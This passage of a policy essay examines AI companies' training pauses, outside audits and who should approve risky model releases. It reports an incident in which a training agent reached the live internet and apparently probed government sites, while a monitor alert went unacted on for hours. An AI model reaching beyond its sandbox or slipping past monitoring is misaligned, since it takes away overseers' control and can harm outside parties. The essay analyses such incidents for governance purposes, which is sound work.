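On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It paused its largest planned training run and much of its work on Astra for longer, while it moved that work to more secure systems. OpenAI says the new security requirements came at great cost and caused delays. These pauses are evidence of restraint, but the company continued smaller training runs and decided for itself how much to stop.

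The written policy was also out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the highest threshold, but it had not done so when it placed Astra there on 1 September 2026. OpenAI had not promised the update, but the update was meant to cover models like Astra.

The September pause is better evidence that a written argument can restrain a company. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, which disproved the assumption in OpenAI's safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. According to the company's account, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet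 blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI had written down an assumption and stopped when it proved false, which is how a trigger for review should work.

The same incident shows how a good rule can fail in practice. In August OpenAI said it expected its teams to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September a person promptly began checking the monitor's alert, but the job still ran for about two and a half hours. If the August rule covered that alert, the staff exceeded the time limit by more than an hour. An auditor would want to know who could have stopped the job and why they did not.

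Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI thus set the condition and judged when it had met it. Both pauses mainly concerned training, and both followed embarrassing incidents while lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. They are therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a profitable, finished model failed its release review without such an incident or outside pressure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, still saw the August pause as a good sign. According to Axios, she thinks pacing means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether or not anyone forces it to.

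Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion four days before OpenAI's announcement. It argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Eadicicco reported that by the end of November it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic's two decisions covered different activities, so the November pause does not prove the August argument wrong. But outsiders had no common standard for judging which company was right in August.

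Companies also change the rules themselves. Anthropic brought three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026, and published a marked-up comparison with each, which makes the changes easy to find. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's public record of its safety goals, is another good model for a change log. It gives the original wording and target date of a goal to build a better way of attacking the company's own safeguards, and records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic made that judgement itself, but readers can still compare the result with the original promise.

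OpenAI publishes material changes to its legal framework within 30 days of making them. A company with that rule could relax a limit, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. A further rule, also newly proposed here, would prevent this by requiring the company to judge each model by the rules in force when its review began, unless the new ones are stricter.

### The state of outside audits

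Outsiders test AI models more than they audit the companies that make them. The UK's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which OpenAI used to fix its products and strengthen its monitoring. This work makes misuse harder, but it does not show whether the chief executive saw the results before approving a release, or whether the company followed its own policy when the results were bad.

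OpenAI largely checks its own compliance. It assesses its legal framework at least once a year and writes a plan to correct any breach of the European code that it finds. The framework lets the company consult outside experts but doesn't require it to. Employees at both companies can report suspected violations, and Anthropic publishes a policy against retaliating against those who do. Such reports can expose problems an auditor would miss, but only if someone is willing to risk their career.

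The Future of Life Institute grades companies from outside, but grading a company is different from inspecting its records of individual releases. An outside evaluator working inside the company could see more. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) still described the effort to place such evaluators as a "quest" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate.

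OpenAI has backed two California bills that could help, SB 813, which concerns the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, which sets standards for AI auditors. Standards matter because a company that can choose both its auditor and the questions the auditor asks will be tempted to pay for an easy audit. At a minimum, the auditor should choose which releases to examine, see the original scores and server records, and publish a conclusion that the company cannot edit. The company could still keep details of its safeguards secret, because publishing them would help attackers.

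### Who should have the final say

A company's board is the easiest choice. Directors can see confidential evidence, act quickly and dismiss a chief executive who ignores them. OpenAI's board can already reverse a release decision. But directors depend on managers for information and have a duty to the company, and none of them has to represent the hospital patients a release might endanger. Once the company is publicly traded, directors will also hear from investors whenever a delay lowers the share price.

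*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* suggests strengthening the internal check by requiring four separate groups to approve a risky release. It contrasts this with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not block. OpenAI's rules resemble that arrangement, since its leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can act without it. Four vetoes would be harder to override, but if the chief executive can replace all four groups, the chief executive still controls the decision.

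An independent reviewer would have less to gain from a release than the company, but a reviewer whom the company pays may lose the contract by saying no. A public body could remove most of that pressure by assigning reviewers and collecting their fees from the companies. This arrangement still would not give a private firm the authority to accept danger on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

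A shared industry body would be closest to the UN's arrangement. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before going past each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that this is appealing because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. The proposal does not yet define the limits or how a company would pass. Even with those details settled, the members would have conflicts of interest. They could delay a competitor's product for commercial reasons, or approve each other's releases because they all want lenient treatment. UN agencies can also trade favours, but they do not profit when another agency's programme fails.

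A regulator has the best claim to decide for the public, and it can bind companies that would never join a voluntary scheme. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. But a government may be slow, short of expertise or moved by politics. In September President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Three months earlier his government had abruptly restricted Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic said added little danger. A regulator can therefore be too lax or too strict, and its mistakes apply to everyone at once.

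Companies also try to shape the rules that would restrain them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft law would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Federal review of new models in the US is currently voluntary, and Axios noted in August that its details were not public.

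No single decision-maker suits every release, and the UN does not use one either. It leaves most decisions to officials in the country and sends those at very high risk to headquarters. An AI company could divide them in a similar way:

| Danger | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | A named person in the company |
| High | The board, if an independent reviewer also agrees |
| Very high | A regulator |
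| Unacceptable | Nobody can approve the release |

This division is new. It keeps routine releases out of the regulator's queue and takes decisions about the most dangerous ones away from the people who would profit from them. The company could still grade a high danger as medium to keep control of the decision, so the auditor should concentrate on grades just below a boundary.

### Whether weighing only gives permission

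A critic could object that the method gives companies a respectable way to do what they already want. If a rule considers only danger, a company over the limit has to stop or add safeguards, but this method also lets it argue that the release is important. Large companies employ many people who are good at writing such arguments. Yemen's 200 top-rated activities are a warning of what could result. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* makes the related point that a company can easily ignore good intentions on paper if it doesn't mean them.

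One answer is that companies already weigh benefits in private, and a written judgement is easier to challenge. This is a good reason to write the judgement down, but a weaker reason to let that judgement justify a more dangerous deployment.

A company can test whether the method is changing its decisions. Before the panel scores a release, the chief executive would write down the form and date they prefer for it and seal the note. Suppose the company does this for 20 releases. If all 20 go ahead as the chief executive preferred, either the leaders' preferences were already sound or the ratings don't affect decisions, and the auditor should look closely at the hardest cases. If the company narrows or delays five of them, the method is probably having an effect. Executives could cheat by writing down a broader or earlier release than they want, so the test works best when the auditor can compare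 the notes with earlier business plans.

This objection should change how a company begins. The UN lets vital work justify more danger partly because someone outside the programme decides, and at very high risk that person is outside the organisation that wants to do the work. A company that approves its own releases lacks that protection. It should not release anything at high or very high danger, however important, until an independent reviewer and a regulator can take the decisions assigned to them. It would still use the importance rating to refuse trivial releases at medium danger, so the rating could only make the company more cautious.

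This means some releases that would save lives will have to wait for an institution that may take years to create. A company could reduce the harm from waiting by looking for narrower forms of release. In the waterworks example, the vetted engineers would still get the model, because the danger of lending it to them never rises above medium.
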